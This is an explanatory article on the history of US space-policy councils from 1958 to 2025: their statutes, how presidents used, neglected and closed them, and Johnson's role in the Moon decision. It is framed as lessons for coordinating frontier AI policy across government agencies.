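# US Space Councils and Their Lessons for Coordinating AI Policy

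## What the space councils were and when they existed

The National Space Council (the Space Council) was a committee of senior United States officials, chaired by the vice president, that advised the president on space policy. It was part of the Executive Office of the President, the group of offices that work directly for the president, and it operated from 1989 to 1993 and again from 2017 to 2025. President Donald Trump revived it in his first term and closed it in his second, on 18 December 2025. The law that created the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) also created an earlier body, the National Aeronautics and Space Council (the 1958 council), which President Richard Nixon abolished in 1973. The basic task of both councils was interagency coordination, which meant getting departments with separate budgets, laws and missions to settle their disputes and act on one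 policy.

This history is relevant to AI policy because responsibility for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, is similarly split among departments with different missions. The Commerce Department controls exports of advanced chips, for example, while the Pentagon decides how the armed forces use AI models. Temporary White House bodies have been responsible for coordinating the departments, most recently the Super Intelligence Force, a task force the White House announced in October 2026. Presidents of both parties have set up, neglected and replaced space-policy bodies for nearly seventy years, so space provides one of the longer records of this kind of arrangement. Two councils are still a small sample, however, and each lesson from space needs its own argument for why it applies to AI.

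### Why space policy needs a coordinator

NASA's founding law, the *National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958 (Unamended)* (1958), gave space activities to a civilian agency but left to the Department of Defense whatever was "peculiar to or primarily associated with" weapons, military operations or national defence. Many projects could fall on either side, since the same rocket can carry a scientific instrument or a spy satellite. Congress therefore made the president decide which agency was responsible for a given activity. If the NASA administrator and the secretary of defense could not agree, either could take the dispute to the president, whose decision was final. Neither official worked for the other, and only the president could give orders to both.

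The number of agencies has grown since then. The Space Review's *Czars versus councils* reported in early 2025 that Adam Routh, a researcher at the consulting firm Deloitte, had counted up to 46 federal organisations with some part in space. The intelligence agencies depend on satellites, the State Department handles diplomacy, and three bodies regulate companies. The Federal Aviation Administration, part of the Transportation Department, licenses launches; the Federal Communications Commission assigns radio frequencies; and the Commerce Department licenses satellites that photograph the Earth. In May 2025, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *A Second Trump National Space Council Would Be Busy*, no agency was yet responsible for regulating newer activities such as satellite repair, private space stations or mining on the Moon. A coordinator therefore has to deal with gaps between the agencies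 as well as overlaps.

A recent presidential memorandum on rockets and launch sites shows how many officials space policy can involve. Trump addressed *The National Space Transportation Policy* (Federal Register, 2026) to fifteen of them, from the secretary of state to the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission. The secretary of the interior has 90 days to identify federal land for a new site where spacecraft can return to Earth, the secretary of transportation has 180 days to evaluate the safety criteria for reentry, and the secretary of commerce has 240 days to produce a development plan. The secretary of war (the administration's title for the secretary of defense) has to be consulted on the choice of land. If the secretary of the interior prefers a place that the secretary of transportation considers unsafe, neither can overrule the other.

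Money makes this harder. Each agency is responsible for its own budget and works under its own laws, so an agency that gives way in a dispute may have to pay for the result with funds meant for something else. Keith Hall, then an assistant secretary of the Air Force, told Congress in 1998 that the agencies' "different funding and jurisdictional arrangements" were the most significant impediment to cooperation. His testimony appears in *The National Space Council* (2016), a history the Congressional Research Service prepared when a revival of the council looked likely.

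### The president's offices, and the two ways to create one

A president has no time to settle every dispute about launch sites or radio frequencies, and the Executive Office of the President exists partly to handle such work. The site menu on the White House page for the launch memorandum, *The National Space Transportation Policy* (2026), lists six of the Executive Office's offices. Two of them recur throughout the history of space policy: the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees the agencies' spending requests, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the White House science office. So does the National Security Council, the president's forum for defence and foreign policy, which has its own staff. These offices prepare decisions for the president and press the agencies to carry them out, but they do not build rockets or operate satellites themselves.

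An office of this kind can be based on a statute, an executive order, or both. A statute is an act of Congress, and undoing it takes another act or a power that Congress has delegated to the president. Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* defines an executive order as a presidential directive that requires executive branch officials to take or stop some action. The president can issue one without a vote in Congress, and a later president can revoke it the same way.

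The National Space Council was based on both a statute and presidential orders. Congress established it in the Executive Office of the President through a short 1988 provision, reproduced in Justia's *2012 US Code* (2012), and required that the vice president chair it. President George H. W. Bush named its members and set out its purpose in a 1989 order. President Joe Biden's 2021 order also set the council's "membership, duties, and responsibilities", according to *Executive Order 14056 on the National Space Council*, a summary by CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency.

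Establishing the council in law did not guarantee that it would be used. When the Congressional Research Service examined its status in 2016, the council had been dormant since 1993, meaning that it had no staff or meetings but was still authorised by a law Congress had never repealed.

### What a council, its chair and its staff do

In 2017 Sky & Telescope, an astronomy magazine, called the Space Council "just a committee of top-level administration officials", a fair description of its formal structure. Under Bush's order the vice president sat with eleven others: the secretaries of state, the treasury, defense, commerce and transportation, the heads of NASA, the budget office and central intelligence, and the president's chief of staff, national security adviser and science adviser. Such a council is "cabinet-level" because its members run departments or work closely with the president,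 and can commit their organisations to a decision, while deputies would usually have to get approval first.

The members are busy and seldom meet as a council. The Space Council held eight formal meetings during Trump's first term and three under Biden, according to *Leveraging a Whole-of-Government Approach to Drive Space Policy Leadership*, a briefing by the Secure World Foundation, a nonprofit that works on the sustainable use of space. Most of the work happens between meetings and falls to the executive secretary, who runs the council's staff day to day. When a question involves several agencies, the staff collect the agencies' positions, look for terms all of them can accept, and draft a proposal. The members then discuss the proposal and decide on it. If it needs the president's authority, it goes to the president, who may sign it as an order or a directive to the agencies.

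The chair's connection to the president matters more than the job of presiding. James Vedda, a policy analyst at the Aerospace Corporation, a federally funded research centre, writes in *National Space Council* (2016) that the 1989 council, with the vice president as chairman, had a more direct link to the president than the committee it replaced. The president kept the legal power throughout. Congress gave the 1958 council the function of advising the president on presidential duties, including resolving disputes between agencies, and the Space Council too could only "advise and assist". A department that disliked a council's conclusion could still appeal to the president.

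People outside government also had a role, though a smaller one. The 1958 council could include up to three members from private life. In 1990, Congress provided for a separate Users' Advisory Group for the Space Council, where companies and other non-government users of space could present their views.

### From 1958 to December 2026

Both presidents and vice presidents have chaired the space councils, although people often describe them as the vice president's bodies. Congress made the president chair of the 1958 council, and Dwight Eisenhower held that position until he left office in January 1961. The vice president took over in April 1961, when President John F. Kennedy signed a change to the law. The 1988 statute required the vice president to chair the Space Council. In the years without a council, most of the officials who led space coordination were science advisers, national security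 advisers or their staff.

Writers also count the councils differently. Sky & Telescope called the council revived in 2017 the third, although legally it was still the second. For the years up to 2016, the table below draws mainly on the histories by the Congressional Research Service and Vedda.

| Period | Body coordinating space policy | Chair or lead | State of the council |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958–January 1961 | 1958 council in law; in practice mostly cabinet and National Security Council meetings | President Eisenhower | In being, little used |
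| 1961–1973 | 1958 council, alongside the president's personal advisers | Vice presidents, beginning with Lyndon Johnson | Active in 1961, much less so later; closed in 1973 |
| 1973–about 1977 | No dedicated body | None | Closed |
| About 1977–1982 | OSTP | President's science adviser | Closed |
| 1982–1989 | Senior Interagency Group on Space, under the National Security Council | National security adviser | Closed |
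| 1989–January 1993 | Space Council | Vice President Dan Quayle | Active |
| 1993–2001 | National Science and Technology Council, with OSTP doing most of the work | President, or a stand-in | Dormant |
| 2001–2009 | Space Policy Coordinating Committee | National Security Council staff | Dormant |
| 2009–2017 | Space Interagency Policy Committee, with OSTP | National Security Council staff | Dormant |
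| June 2017–January 2025 | Space Council | Vice presidents Mike Pence, then Kamala Harris | Active |
| January–December 2025 | No working council | Vice President JD Vance, by statute only | Dormant |
| December 2025–December 2026 | OSTP | President's science adviser | Closed by executive order |

Accounts differ slightly on how much Eisenhower used the council. Sky & Telescope says he never called a meeting, while the Congressional Research Service says only that he did not use it extensively, which is the safer claim. He hired no permanent staff for it, and an acting secretary on loan from NASA filled the top post, according to The Space Review.

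According to the Secure World Foundation, every administration since the 1950s has had some process for making space policy across agencies, even when there was no space council, though often the process was not reserved for space. These arrangements were most limited after 1973. Vedda finds that the White House then had no space advisory group until President Jimmy Carter's administration, when the science adviser's office took on the job.

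No official announced in 2025 that the council had stopped work, so the evidence that it was dormant comes from people watching the White House. In April a space policy veteran complained that the administration had "no space council, no space person," according to *The Eternal Return of the National Space Council* in the trade newsletter Payload. In May the press reported that Trump would keep the council, but four months later the Planetary Society's *The Space Advocate* (2025) still found no White House staff position dedicated to civil space policy. The council existed on paper throughout this period because Biden's order remained in force.

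Trump revoked that order in the White House's *Ensuring American Space Superiority* (2025) and made the assistant to the president for science and technology, who also heads OSTP, responsible for coordinating the new policy. The arrangement has held since. ExecutiveGov's *OSTP Takes Lead in Coordinating National Space Policy After Council Revocation* reports that Charlie Powell, an OSTP official, described the office in March 2026 as the government's coordinator and integrator for space matters. Trump gave the same adviser the coordinating role in the launch memorandum that August. The 2025 order closed the council but did not mention the 1988 statute, which an executive order cannot repeal.

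### Effectiveness, survival and continuity

The table shows when the councils were active, which is not enough to judge whether they succeeded. Effectiveness, survival and continuity are separate things. Effectiveness is whether a body changed what agencies did. Survival is whether the body continued to exist. Continuity is whether its work and policies continued, with or without it.

A space council's policies can outlast it, as the 2025 closure shows. The Space Council of Trump's first term led the drafting of a series of presidential directives. One of them, Space Policy Directive 3 of June 2018, assigned the Commerce Department to be the government's point of contact for civil and commercial satellite operators, so that the military, which had been warning them of possible collisions, could concentrate on its own mission. In December 2025 Trump revoked the council's order and amended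 this directive in the same document. He removed the promise that basic services would be "free of direct user fees" and left the rest of the directive in place.

Scott Pace, the council's executive secretary in the first term, told SpacePolicyOnline for *Trump Issues Executive Order to Ensure U.S. Space Superiority* that the order left most of that term's space policy decisions in place. All seven first-term directives also remain listed in *U.S. Space Policies*, from the Commerce Department's Office of Space Commerce. The listing alone is weak evidence that they are still in force, because Biden's revoked order is still listed too. A directive's effectiveness also depends on how much it changed Commerce's conduct, and staying in force doesn't show that.

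The council created in 1958 was most active, according to Vedda, in April and May 1961, when the Kennedy administration was settling on the Moon landing as a national goal, but it continued to exist for another twelve years.

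## How the councils were created in law and how they were closed

Congress initiated both space councils, and each time the sitting president tried to prevent the council's creation. Congress overcame this opposition by dropping provisions that would have limited the president's control of the council. As a result, presidents have found it easier to close or neglect the councils.

### The 1958 act and Eisenhower's attempt to undo it

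In 1958 Lyndon Johnson, then the Senate majority leader, wanted a policy board in the White House that would keep both military and civilian space programmes strong. The Eisenhower administration had proposed a weaker body, a large board to advise the head of the new civilian agency, according to the history *Birth of NASA*. Eisenhower thought Johnson's board would usurp his authority to run the White House as he wanted, and he did not consider space important enough to need one. The Space Review's *A new space council?* recounts that when the two men met, Johnson proposed that the president chair the board and define its scope, and Eisenhower agreed.

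Under the Space Act, the council's members were the president, the secretaries of state and defense, the head of NASA and the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. According to a summary from the JFK Library, the president could add one more federal official and three private citizens with the Senate's consent. The act made the president personally responsible for developing a "comprehensive program" of space activities and surveying its operations. The council's only function was to advise him on those duties.

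Eisenhower soon wanted to abolish both his space planning duties and the council. In *Special Message to the Congress Recommending Amendments*, sent on 14 January, Eisenhower (1960) argued that a single programme covering civilian and military work did not exist and was "in fact unattainable". The Pentagon undertook space projects only to meet military requirements, so he considered them part of the defence programme. He said the president had needed to supervise closely while projects and staff moved from the Pentagon to NASA, but that transition was over and NASA could now plan its own work. Once Congress repealed the president's planning duties, the council would have nothing left to advise him on.

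Under Eisenhower's proposal, either NASA or the Pentagon could still bring a dispute to the president, who would also decide which of them developed each new launch vehicle, so that they did not both build the same rocket. Eisenhower wrote that the law should require the agencies to consult and keep each other informed, but "should not prescribe the specific means of doing so". This design was reasonable for a field with two main agencies, but it is harder to apply to one with dozens, where many disputes involve neither NASA nor the Pentagon.

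### The 1961 amendment

The council was still in law when Eisenhower left office, and President Kennedy decided to use it. In his *Letter to the President of the Senate* of 10 April, Kennedy (1961) told Congress that he contemplated making the council "an active and useful instrumentality" with the vice president as chairman. Congress responded within fifteen days with *Public Law 87-26* (1961), which placed the council in the Executive Office of the President and made the vice president, now Johnson, its chairman.

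The amendment also removed the private members and broadened the council's subject from cooperation between NASA and the Pentagon to cooperation "among all departments and agencies". A third change, to the council's function, mattered more in the long run. The 1958 act had tied this function to duties that the president was obliged to perform. The Congressional Research Service notes that the council was now to advise and assist the president "as he may request". Its work therefore depended on his requests, and he could legally make none.

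The new wording suited people who worried about an overactive council. According to The Space Review, James Webb, the NASA administrator, feared that Johnson would use it to run the civilian space programme, and obtained a promise from Kennedy that the president would control its agenda. The council helped to prepare the Moon decision that spring, but it never again had the same influence. As president, Johnson increasingly set up special groups for particular issues, and Nixon gave his review of the space programme to a separate task group in 1969. The words "as he may request" made it lawful for presidents to bypass the council, but are unlikely to have caused them to do so, since Eisenhower had neglected it under the stricter text.

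### Nixon's reorganisation plan

Nixon closed the council after his re-election, as part of a broad reorganisation of the Executive Office. He used a law that let presidents merge or abolish executive bodies by sending Congress a plan, which took effect unless either chamber voted against it within a set period. The council was the only item specific to space in the list of abolitions in *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1973*, printed in the Statutes at Large, where it came fourth, after the Office of Emergency Preparedness, one of that office's functions and a civil defence advisory council.

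Congress had created the council by statute, but members of Congress saw little point in defending it. The House Committee on Government Operations observed at the time that a president "cannot be compelled to utilize a policymaking and advisory apparatus" against his own preferences. The provision that had authorised the council stayed in the statute book for 37 years after the council legally ceased to exist. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress repealed the provision only in 2010, while tidying up the space laws.

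### Reagan's veto and the 1988 compromise

The campaign for a second council grew out of frustration with how the Reagan administration made space policy. From 1982, the Senior Interagency Group on Space, a committee under the National Security Council, handled this work. In The Space Review's *Is creating a National Space Council the best choice?*, the space historian John Logsdon explains that the Democrats who led Congress objected that decisions would be secretive and that Congress could not force the national security adviser to testify, because that post, unlike that of OSTP director, does not require Senate confirmation.

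In 1986 the National Commission on Space, an outside panel, recommended bringing the council back, and members of Congress wrote one into the bill authorising NASA's programmes for 1987. According to Logsdon, the Senate would have had to approve the council's executive secretary, who could then be made to testify. The administration asked Congress to remove the council from the bill. The White House's *Statement of Administration Policy* on the House bill called it "an unnecessary bureaucracy" and argued that the cabinet already had enough authority to coordinate the agencies.

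Congress kept the council in the bill, but Reagan blocked the bill with a pocket veto on 14 November 1986. He left it unsigned after Congress had adjourned, so it did not become law and Congress had no chance to override him. In his memorandum explaining the veto, Reagan (1986) called the council an "unacceptable interference with my discretion and flexibility" in organising the Executive Office. He added that it would duplicate the work of three existing groups without improving policymaking. He also objected to two unrelated provisions, on space shuttle launch priorities and on buying American goods. The veto had little effect on NASA, because Congress had already provided its money for the year in a separate law.

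To avoid another veto, Congress dropped the council from the next year's bill. It tried again in 1988, and the administration repeated its veto threat on 20 October. The White House's *Statement of Administration Policy* (1988) again objected to interference with the president's "discretion and flexibility". Reagan signed the bill four weeks later.

Two things had changed since 1986. George H. W. Bush had won the presidential election, and The Space Review reports that Reagan dropped his opposition when he learned that Bush supported a council. The final law also made the executive secretary a presidential appointee who did not need Senate confirmation. The council would be established on 1 February 1989, twelve days after Reagan left office, so the interference he had complained of would affect Bush, who did not mind it. Logsdon describes the council as forced on "a reluctant White House",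 which is true of Reagan's White House but much less so of Bush's.

Section 501 of the 1988 act (Public Law 100-685), as printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 51—National and Commercial Space Programs*, reads "there is established in the Executive Office of the President the National Space Council", although The Space Review describes the language as recommending a council without requiring one. The 1958 act had listed the first council's members and functions, while the 1988 act asked the president to work these out and report them to Congress by 1 March 1989. Bush set them out in Executive Order 12675 on 20 April, citing the need for "a coordinated process" to develop space policy and monitor how agencies carried it out.

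### The lapse of 1993

President Bill Clinton had promised during his campaign to cut the White House organisation by a quarter. As part of that effort, the Space Council stopped work soon after he took office in January 1993. Logsdon writes that the administration "deactivated (rather than abolished)" it. The saving was small because the law allowed the council only seven staff of its own. Logsdon also thinks the council had not shown enough value to survive a change of administration.

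Clinton did not need a legal instrument to close the Space Council. He amended Bush's executive order in September 1993, but according to the notes in the U.S. Code, the order was not superseded until 2017. In November 1993 he created the National Science and Technology Council and told it to "oversee the duties of" the Space Council, among other bodies. The Space Council was inactive for twenty-four years, though it still had a statute, an executive order and a list of members.

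A bill before the House science committee in March 1994 would have repealed the council's statute, but the committee voted to remove that provision. According to the Congressional Research Service, the committee considered the council "an effective mechanism" for coordination and urged Clinton to restore it. He did not, but the committee's vote shows that the law's survival in those years was not just an oversight.

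### Revival and closure by executive order

Because the 1988 law was still in force, President Trump could bring the council back without a vote in Congress. Two of his campaign advisers had promised the revival in an October 2016 article, complaining that space policy was "uncoordinated within the federal government". His transition team included Mark Albrecht, who had run the council's staff under Bush. Trump signed Executive Order 13803 on 30 June 2017. The White House announcement, *President Trump Issues Executive Order on Reviving the National Space Council*, gave broad reasons: American leadership in space, a stronger economy and national security.

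President Biden kept the council but replaced the order governing it. Executive Order 14056 of 1 December 2021 revoked Trump's order and its 2020 amendment, and named twenty officials as members, compared with twelve under Bush. The additions included the secretaries of labor, education and agriculture. Biden could expand the council because Congress had left its membership to the president. His order also required the council to meet at least once a year, which the 1988 law does not.

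That duty lasted only as long as a president cared about it. The council "was never revived in Trump's second term", according to Payload's *Trump Signs Space Superiority Executive Order*. Nobody outside the government could have sued over a missed meeting, because the order that imposed the duty contained the usual clause stating that it created no enforceable rights against the United States.

Trump ended the arrangement on 18 December 2025 with Executive Order 14369. The sentence revoking Biden's order gives no reason, stating only that the new order "supersedes" it and that it "is hereby revoked". Trump may have had no further use for a council once the same order had given its work to his science adviser. This is inferred from the order's structure and does not explain why he preferred the science adviser.

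The best reporting on the motives for closing the council dates from January 2025, eleven months before the closure. Joey Roulette of Reuters cited three unnamed people familiar with the administration's plans, who said that Trump's aides and the chief lobbyist of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, had told associates that the council was a "waste of time". One said that Trump's team had contacted NASA during the transition but not the council, and that the council's offices were mostly empty. Two said that closing it would help fulfil a campaign promise to reduce federal bureaucracy. Roulette also noted that the council had frustrated space companies in 2023 by proposing more government supervision of their activities in orbit.

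These accounts help explain why nobody staffed the council in January. They are weaker evidence about December, because the May rumours that SpacePolicyOnline recalled suggest the administration's intentions had changed in between. Not all of the industry shared SpaceX's reported view, and in the spring Payload described "clamor from industry for more coordination".

### What remains on paper

Section 501 of the 1988 act appears in the U.S. Code as a note beneath the section that establishes NASA. A provision printed as a note is still law, so the Space Council still exists legally, although Trump closed it as a working body.

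The council is also less defined than it was during its first dormancy, when Bush's order still named its members and functions. No such order has been in force since December 2025, and the statute identifies only one member, the vice president. A future president could define them again by signing a new order, as Trump did in 2017.

The table lists the main provisions Congress has enacted for the council and what each can require of a president who does not want a council. The funding figure comes from the *National Space Council Authorization Act of 1990* (1990).

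| Provision | Content | Practical force since December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 act, section 501(a) | Establishes the council, chaired by the vice president | Settles who presides if the council meets; does not require a meeting |
| 1988 act, section 501(b) | Requires a report to Congress on members and functions by 1 March 1989 | None; the duty applied once |
| 1988 act, section 501(c) | Allows up to seven staff, headed by a civilian executive secretary whom the president appoints | Limits the staff but sets no minimum |
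| 1990 authorisation act | Exempts up to six employees from normal hiring and pay rules; authorises $1.2 million for fiscal 1990 | The hiring exemption remains; the funding figure covered one year |
| 1990 NASA authorisation act, section 121 | Requires the council to set up a Users' Advisory Group and meet it at least once a year | A continuing duty, but one that falls on a council with no staff |

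The law says that the council "may" employ a staff and that the president "shall" appoint an executive secretary to head it. Because the staff is optional, the second provision is more naturally read as settling who chooses its head than as ordering the president to appoint one. The council's duty to meet the Users' Advisory Group is clearer. Congress exempted the group from the rule under which federal advisory committees normally expire after two years. Yet in 2016 the Congressional Research Service could not establish whether the group had ever existed in the 1990s. If it had not, the council ignored its one recurring legal duty while it was fully staffed and active. The service suggested that if Congress wanted such a group, it could require regular reports on the group's work.

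A president does not have to set up the council just because Congress funds it, either. SpacePolicyOnline's *House Appropriators Also Reject Trump-Proposed NASA Cuts, Fund National Space Council* reports that a House committee's draft spending bill in July 2025 included $1.925 million for the council, the same as the year before, although the administration had not set one up. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Senate Report 119-44*, on the corresponding Senate bill, also covered the council. Such funds would have paid for a staff if Trump had wanted one, but he revoked the order in December 2025.

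The statute constrains a president who wants a different kind of council. In 2008 the Allard Commission, a panel Congress had requested to review military space organisation, recommended reviving the council with the national security adviser as chair. Congress would have had to amend the statute to allow this, because it makes the vice president the chair. The limit of seven staff matters less, because agencies can lend the council employees, known as detailees, and usually keep paying them.

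### Congress's claim and the president's

The dispute behind these laws is over who may design the president's own office. Congress clearly has the general power to create federal offices, and it established several of the Executive Office's bodies by statute. The Constitution lets a president demand written opinions from department heads, which suggests that he can choose where to seek advice, but it has no rule on whether Congress can make him consult a particular committee.

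Congress's case for a council established by law rests on accountability. Agencies spend public money on space under laws that Congress wrote, but if the White House settles their disputes in a closed committee, legislators may have nobody to question about the result. A statutory council has a known chair, and the version Reagan vetoed would also have had a chief of staff vetted by the Senate before appointment. Some companies supported a council for a related reason. In 1999 an industry witness told the House science committee that reactivating it would help keep space "on the national agenda".

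Senate confirmation of the executive secretary would have given Congress less than its supporters hoped. The Congressional Research Service warned in 2016 that council members and staff might refuse to testify by claiming executive privilege, the president's right to keep certain advice confidential. Confirmation would not have prevented such claims. The Senate could have questioned the nominee and sought promises of cooperation before voting, which would have been useful but would not have opened policymaking to the public.

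The president's case is that advice works only if he trusts his advisers. He can ignore an adviser imposed by Congress and will then consult someone else, leaving two channels of advice instead of one. Reagan made the practical side of this argument when he complained of duplication. He also objected to losing control of his office, but he did not claim that the bill was unconstitutional, and two years later he signed a weaker version. His objection is therefore better evidence of what presidents will resist than of the legal limits on Congress.

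In practice, presidents have decided whether to use the councils Congress created. Eisenhower largely ignored a council whose members and functions Congress had specified, and Clinton stopped using one that Congress had left almost undefined. By 2008 Congress had become more cautious. A Senate bill that year would have expressed the view that the president "should appoint members" to the Space Council, but the version that became law asked him only to organise space policy effectively, "such as by means of" the council "or other appropriate mechanisms". Neither version would have bound him. As a candidate that year, Barack Obama promised to revive the council, but as president he chose another mechanism. Logsdon attributes the decision to opposition from government space organisations, especially those in national security, and to a general reluctance to enlarge the White House staff.

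## Why the chair's access to the president mattered

A president who keeps a space council still has to decide how much to support its chair, the vice president, who cannot give orders to the secretary of defense or the head of NASA. If these officials expect the president to adopt the council's recommendation anyway, they have good reason to accept it, because they would lose goodwill by appealing and wouldn't change the outcome. If they expect the president to take their side, they can ignore the chair. A chair with the president's support can even affect an agency head's career, as Vice President Quayle did when he helped get NASA's administrator replaced. But the chair can lose that support even if the council's governing law, members and staff stay the same.

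Members of the 1958 space council could go around it without seeming to, because each had direct access to the president, according to the *Edward C. Welsh Oral History Interview* (1964). Welsh, an economist, ran the council's staff under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson. The president presided over the National Security Council and could make decisions on the spot, while the space council could only send him recommendations. Welsh saw a legal reason for this limit. The Constitution gives the vice president, who chaired the space council, no part in running the executive branch, so a council with the power to decide might have needed a different chair.

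### From Gagarin's flight to Kennedy's speech

Kennedy had no settled space policy when he took office in January 1961. Logsdon's *Planning for a Lunar Journey* describes the signals as ambiguous even on whether NASA would keep running large programmes. In March Kennedy added $125.7 million to NASA's budget request, most of it for more powerful rockets. Welsh attended the meeting that settled the increase and recalled that nobody mentioned the Moon.

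On 12 April the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person to orbit the Earth. Two days later Kennedy discussed a Moon landing with James Webb, the head of NASA, but put off a decision when Webb estimated the cost at more than $20 billion, according to American Spacecraft's *Reevaluating NASA's Priorities*. Kennedy called Johnson to the White House the following week, as the American-backed invasion of Cuba was failing at the Bay of Pigs.

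In his *Memorandum for Vice President*, Kennedy (1961) then asked Johnson five questions. The first was whether the United States could beat the Soviets with a laboratory in space, a trip around the Moon or a landing, or whether some other project offered "dramatic results in which we could win". The others covered costs, working hours, rocket fuels and whether the country was making its maximum effort. Kennedy added that he had told Webb, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and Jerome Wiesner, the White House science adviser, to cooperate fully.

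Kennedy's instruction gave Johnson more authority than the law did, and the agencies cooperated because the president had told them to. Kennedy addressed Johnson as chairman of the council five days before Congress passed the amendment that gave him the post.

Johnson held meetings day after day with council members, Air Force and Navy officers, budget officials and Wernher von Braun, NASA's leading rocket engineer. He also invited three businessmen, including the head of the broadcaster CBS, to find out whether the public would support a larger programme. Welsh recalled that the businessmen were keener than the officials, though three executives are a poor sample of the public. When people worried about the cost, Johnson asked whether they would rather live in a second-rate nation.

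Welsh drafted the reply, and Johnson signed it on 28 April, eight days after receiving the questions. In *Evaluation of Space Program*, Johnson (1961) told Kennedy that with a strong effort the United States could, by 1966 or 1967, be the first to send people around the Moon or land them there. He argued that a landing was worth attempting even if the Soviets got there first.

In a letter to Johnson the next day, von Braun explained why the United States had its best chance of beating the Soviets at the hardest goal, a crewed Moon landing. An existing Soviet rocket could put several people into orbit, so the United States would probably lose a race to build a space laboratory. Landing a crew on the Moon and bringing it home required a rocket about ten times as powerful. Neither country had one, so the Soviets would have much less of a head start.

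Johnson still needed Congress to pay for it. On 3 May he brought in Robert Kerr, the Democrat who chaired the Senate space committee, and Styles Bridges, its senior Republican. Webb questioned whether this was the time to ask for $33 billion over ten years, and said it would be a national disgrace to begin and then stop for lack of money. His deputy, Hugh Dryden, said NASA was "fishing" for guidance on how much support it would get.

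Kerr promised to help if the plan had the president's backing, but according to the minutes he added that if the president was not convinced, "Kerr backs out". Johnson answered that Kennedy would stand behind the council's recommendations, although Kennedy had not yet approved a plan. The assurance was believable because Kennedy had ordered the review and had told reporters on 21 April that if the country could reach the Moon before the Russians, it should.

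Members of Congress also had reasons to trust the plan. American Spacecraft recounts that Kerr, who had employed Webb in the 1950s, told colleagues that if Webb thought a landing was possible, it could be done. On 4 May, Overton Brooks (1961), chair of the House space committee, sent Johnson a memorandum that listed an aggressive Moon programme among the options.

The next day Alan Shepard became the first American in space. One of Kennedy's advisers had suggested delaying the flight in case it failed, and Welsh claimed to have ended the discussion by asking, "Why postpone a success?" Welsh thought the flight reassured the doubters but did not settle whether to go to the Moon.

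Officials from NASA, the Pentagon and the budget office worked through the following weekend on a detailed plan, because Johnson wanted it finished before he left for Southeast Asia. Webb and McNamara signed it on 8 May, and Johnson passed it to Kennedy unchanged the same day. Webb and McNamara asked for an extra $626 million in the first year, all but $77 million of it for NASA, and proposed a Moon landing before the end of the decade. They admitted that such projects might be "economically unjustified" by ordinary standards, but argued that the prestige was worth having in the Cold War. Kennedy asked Congress for the money on 25 May, in a speech titled "Special Message on Urgent National Needs" in DPLA's *International Politics*, a collection of historical documents.

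### Was it the council or Johnson?

The Congressional Research Service credits the council with preparing the 28 April memorandum, but the council hardly existed as an organisation at the time. When Welsh started work on 24 March, he had no office, desk, budget or staff. Until September 1961, he had two administrators he had worked with before, one person on loan from the National Security Council, two secretaries and a messenger, according to *The National Aeronautics and Space Council* (Larsen, 1963), a study by a lawyer who had spent parts of two summers on the staff.

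The meetings were not ordinary council meetings either. The minutes for 3 May are titled "Vice President's Ad Hoc Meeting", and the senators and businessmen took part alongside officials from the member agencies. The detailed plan came from the organisations that would have to carry it out and pay for it. Johnson set the pace, pressed a hesitant Webb for figures and won over the senators. He and Welsh did most of the work, through informal meetings held in the council's name.

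Johnson may also have influenced the choice of goal less than the sequence suggests. American Spacecraft concludes from the wording of the April questions that Kennedy already had a good idea of what he wanted. If so, he mainly learned from the review whether a landing was feasible and who would support it.

The policy on communications satellites is better evidence of what the council could do as a body. In *Interview with Edward C. Welsh* (Safely, 1984), Welsh described the government's position on the satellites when Kennedy took office as "confusion". On 15 June 1961 Kennedy asked Johnson to have the council recommend a policy. Welsh drafted one with officials from ten agencies. The council, joined by the attorney general and the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, went through it word for word and approved it unanimously. On 24 July Kennedy issued the policy, which favoured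 private ownership under conditions that protected the public.

Welsh then led the drafting of the law that set up a private satellite corporation, which Kennedy signed on 31 August 1962. The evidence for the council's role comes mostly from Welsh and from Larsen, whose study Welsh cleared for publication. Still, the policy and the law both came within fifteen months of Kennedy's request. The question involved antitrust law, foreign policy and radio frequencies as well as rockets, so no single agency could have settled it, and the agencies needed the council more than they had for the Moon landing.

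### How the council lost influence

Welsh estimated that the council held about 15 formal meetings under Kennedy, while he himself held 150 or 200 with agency officials. The Congressional Research Service attributes the council's decline to Kennedy's strong personal relationships with Webb and Wiesner, who could both advise him directly. Poor attendance and a lack of staff were not the cause, since members usually came in person and the council had 29 employees by the end of 1962.

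Wiesner had advised Kennedy on space before the council was revived. The Wiesner Committee's *Report to the President-Elect of the Ad Hoc Committee on Space* (1961) came out ten days before the inauguration. Welsh's office and Wiesner's usually told each other what they were telling the president, but Kennedy did not always have time to hear from everyone else after discussing a subject with Wiesner.

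In 1962 Webb and Wiesner disagreed about how to reach the Moon. NASA wanted to land from an orbit around the Moon, while Wiesner's side preferred a method based on an orbit around the Earth. When Kennedy visited NASA's rocket centre in Huntsville, Alabama, that September, von Braun and Wiesner argued about it in front of him, within earshot of reporters. The council received a briefing but did not rule on the dispute. Welsh thought the agency responsible for the landing should choose the method, and Kennedy agreed.

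That was a sensible way to settle an engineering question, but it left the council little say in the largest space programme. Larsen called the council "only an interested observer" of major NASA and Pentagon decisions. The council mattered more to smaller agencies, which wanted allies in their arguments with NASA, the Pentagon and the budget office. The chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, for example, sought the council staff's support for nuclear power in space. When the commission wanted to launch its first nuclear power supply from Cape Canaveral, with a slight risk of debris falling on Cuba, the council coordinated the policy decisions.

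The council had more trouble with a general statement of national space policy, which was much closer to its main purpose. Its staff worked on one throughout 1962, but The Space Review reports that the project failed when Webb opposed it. A single member with his own access to Kennedy could block the others, and Johnson had no power to overrule him.

Kennedy continued to use Johnson for particular reviews. In April 1963 he sent Johnson another five questions about the space programme. A NASA reply, available from the Center for Space Policy and Strategy (2021), compares the agency's plans under Eisenhower and Kennedy. Johnson could get answers from NASA when Kennedy wanted them, but this did not restore the council's general influence.

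Kennedy's assassination that November left the council without a chair, because Johnson became president and the country had no vice president until Hubert Humphrey took office in January 1965. Johnson knew the council better than any other president, yet he often bypassed it. Webb could go to him directly, and most agencies ignored the council when they made policy.

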